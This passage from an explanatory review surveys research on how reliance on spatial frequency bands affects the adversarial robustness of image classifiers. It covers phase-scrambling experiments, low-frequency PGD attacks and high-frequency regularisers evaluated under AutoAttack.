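Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer particular bands, without any brain data. They did this by scrambling the phases of waves in some of the training images, which shifts the stripes sideways at random. Edges appear where many waves line up, so random phases destroy edges and shapes but leave the strength of every wave unchanged. If a wave has phase $\phi$ and the random phase is $\phi_r$, the new phase is

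$$\phi'=\arg\left(M\,e^{i\phi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for frequencies that keep their phase and falls to 0 for those whose phase is scrambled. Scrambling discourages a network from relying on these frequencies more effectively than filtering does, because it leaves misleading content there instead of removing it.

For each setting, Shao and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, each with different random starting weights. In most conditions, a weak version scrambled 30 per cent of the training images and a strong version 50 per cent, but the strong version of one low-frequency condition, which mixed several masks, scrambled 80 per cent. The researchers attacked the networks with PGD at seven limits from 1/255 to 7/255 and combined the accuracies into one score.

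| Frequencies that kept their phase | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with the strong version |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one gradual cut-off | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, several gradual cut-offs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
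| All except the human band | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

The gradual cut-offs matter because earlier blurring experiments had used them. On a 224-pixel image, Li and colleagues' blur passes half of a 28-cycle wave, so it keeps part of the human band. But the human band on its own did worse than low frequencies on their own, which suggests that the benefits of blurring did not come from that part.

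The perturbations for the new networks confirmed that training had shifted their reliance to the intended frequency bands. When Shao and colleagues filtered images instead of scrambling them, the shifts were less precise and no network became more robust.

The brain-matched networks had started from pretrained weights, so for a fairer comparison Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks with a closely matched procedure. One kept only the phases below 3.5 cycles. Its reliance shifted about twice as far as that of the brain-matched networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The other used several gradual cut-offs. Its reliance shifted up to four times as far, and it was about as robust as the network matched to a brain region called LO.

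Shao and colleagues call the gains modest, and they are modest relative to the size of the shift. But LO is the sixth of the seven regions in their list, and they describe robustness as rising along the chain, so the better low-frequency network may have equalled or beaten most of the brain-matched ones.

### What the experiment rules out

The results make it very unlikely that reliance on the human band explains the robustness of the brain-matched networks. Networks made to rely on that band became less robust, even when they were also made to rely on low frequencies, which brought their profile closer to that of the brain-matched networks. However, scrambling also spoils many training images. If this made the networks worse at recognising ordinary photographs, their scores under attack would fall too, which could account for some of the lost robustness.

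The conclusion is weaker for low frequencies. The brain-matched networks became much more robust with only small shifts toward low frequencies, so the shifts alone cannot explain the gains. Shao and colleagues accept that the shifts may still contribute. The experiment also did not include adversarially trained networks, whose robustness could have a different source.

Biasing a network through its training images also has limits, because it pushes the whole network towards one frequency band, whereas neighbouring neurons in the brain prefer a variety of frequencies. Those preferences may also depend on how the visual system is wired, which training images cannot imitate. A fixed blur layer is closer to a constraint from wiring, but Shao and colleagues point out that it also changes the gradients used for training and attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of frequency.

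### An explanation based on geometry

Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how a network arranges images in its hidden layers. If all pictures of cats lie close together and far from all pictures of lorries, a small perturbation is less likely to move an image across the boundary between them. Low frequencies carry coarse shape, which stays stable from one view of an object to the next. A network that groups images this way would then come to rely on low frequencies as a side effect.

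They checked whether the frequency-biased networks arranged their responses to images as the brain does. For 1,000 photographs, they measured the distance between every pair of responses, both in the network and in one person's brain scans, and correlated the two sets of distances. Most of the biased networks were no more similar to the brain than an ordinary network was. The strong version with several gradual cut-offs was slightly more similar to two of the three brain regions tested, but still much less similar than the brain-matched networks.

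This fits the geometric explanation but does not establish it, because a brain-like arrangement could accompany robustness without causing it. The best support comes from the earlier project, where training networks to copy only coarse features of the brain's arrangement produced much the same pattern of gains.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also found that blur was not the main factor in making networks rely on shape. They trained networks on images that gradually became sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail, imitating how human vision develops from birth to the age of 25. The full programme raised the share of decisions based on shape from 34 to 85 per cent. Blur alone raised it only to 41 per cent, and limiting the network's sensitivity to contrast raised it to 73 per cent. They report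 that the full programme also made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, but their comparison of its separate parts concerns shape.

### Can a network rely too much on low frequencies?

Adversarial training is known to make networks worse at recognising objects in fog or at reduced contrast, both of which alter an image's low frequencies. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) attributes this to over-reliance on low frequencies. It finds that networks modelled on biological vision use both low and middle frequencies and handle both kinds of damage well.

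An attacker might exploit the same over-reliance. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition. These defences processed each image, for example by removing noise or resizing it at random, before passing it to adversarially trained networks. They used a version of PGD that could change only some frequencies. In one setting, it could change only the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 frequencies, or about 18 per cent.

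Low-frequency perturbations fooled the defended networks about as often as they fooled an undefended one. Perturbations restricted to the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies were less effective, so the advantage did not come just from having fewer numbers to optimise. The winning defence added no protection against low-frequency perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network behind it.

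Restricting perturbations to low frequencies mainly helped attackers with few steps or without access to the complete defence. With ten steps and full access to the adversarially trained network, an unrestricted attack did at least as well when any wrong label counted as success. An unrestricted attack can also use low frequencies, so robust accuracy measured with a strong white-box attack already reflects this weakness. The perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255, which is four times the usual limit for ImageNet today.

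On CIFAR-10, restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack. Against an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, the success rate fell from 54.6 per cent with all frequencies to 46.4 per cent with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5 per cent with the lowest 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 attack used only 16 of the 1,024 frequencies, yet its success rate was still about twice the network's 12.9 per cent error rate on clean images. Sharma and colleagues think that such small images lack the range of frequencies that makes ImageNet networks vulnerable. They leave open whether robustness at low frequencies is inherently difficult or adversarial training produces too few low-frequency perturbations.

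In a 2025 experiment, much of the remaining weakness was also at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with filtered CIFAR-10 images on two adversarially trained convolutional networks. When only low and middle frequencies remained, accuracy was already lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Adding the high frequencies back did not make accuracy collapse as it did in ordinary convolutional networks.

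### Regularisers that work alongside adversarial training

If adversarially trained networks neglect high frequencies, making them use more of these might improve robustness further. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, added a small module after the first convolutional layer. A high-pass filter helps the module to compute an attention map $A$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each hidden value to treat as high-frequency. Three extra convolutional layers process that part, and the module adds the rest back unchanged. The regulariser is

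$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\|A_{ij}\|}{\|1-A_{ij}\|}-\varpi\right|$$

for $N$ images and $C$ channels, with $\lambda$ and the target ratio $\varpi$ both set to 0.1. If the map has the same value everywhere, the penalty is zero at 1/11, or about 0.09. It therefore stops the network from ignoring the high-frequency part, but also discourages it from relying on that part heavily.

Huang and colleagues proposed a different penalty, spectral alignment. For each training image, they take the Fourier transform of the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked version and penalise the difference:

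$$\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i\big\|\mathcal F(f(x_i))-\mathcal F(f(x_i+\delta_i))\big\|_1$$

The order of the class scores in that output is arbitrary, so "frequency" in this formula is unrelated to spatial frequency in an image. With squared differences and a length-preserving transform, the penalty would be identical to comparing the scores directly. Huang and colleagues use absolute differences, which makes the penalty slightly different, but it still does not target any spatial frequency.

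The next table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two methods have different baselines because the attention module used a WideResNet and spectral alignment used a ResNet-18.

| Dataset and method | Clean: before / after | AutoAttack: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attention module | 85.17 / 85.89 | 51.69 / 53.76 |
| CIFAR-100, attention module | 60.89 / 61.86 | 27.86 / 30.27 |
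| CIFAR-10, spectral alignment | 81.98 / 80.04 | 48.19 / 50.02 |
| CIFAR-100, spectral alignment | 54.18 / 49.23 | 23.77 / 26.09 |

Both methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points. Spectral alignment lowered clean accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, although a version that computed its clean outputs with a running average of the network's weights avoided most of the drop. Its gain on CIFAR-10 looked twice as large under 20-step PGD (3.7 points) as under AutoAttack.

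When Zhang and colleagues encouraged adversarially trained networks to use high frequencies, the networks became slightly more robust and their clean accuracy rose. If relying on low frequencies were the source of their robustness, this should have made them less robust.

However, much of the gain may come from the extra layers. In a separate test on a ResNet-18, adversarial training alone gave 47.10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the module without the regulariser raised this to 47.83 per cent, and the regulariser added another 0.50 points. Differences between training runs could account for much of a gain that small. Zhang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, to check that the module was not just hiding gradients from the attacker. The module helped against these attacks too, by 0.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10-sized networks.
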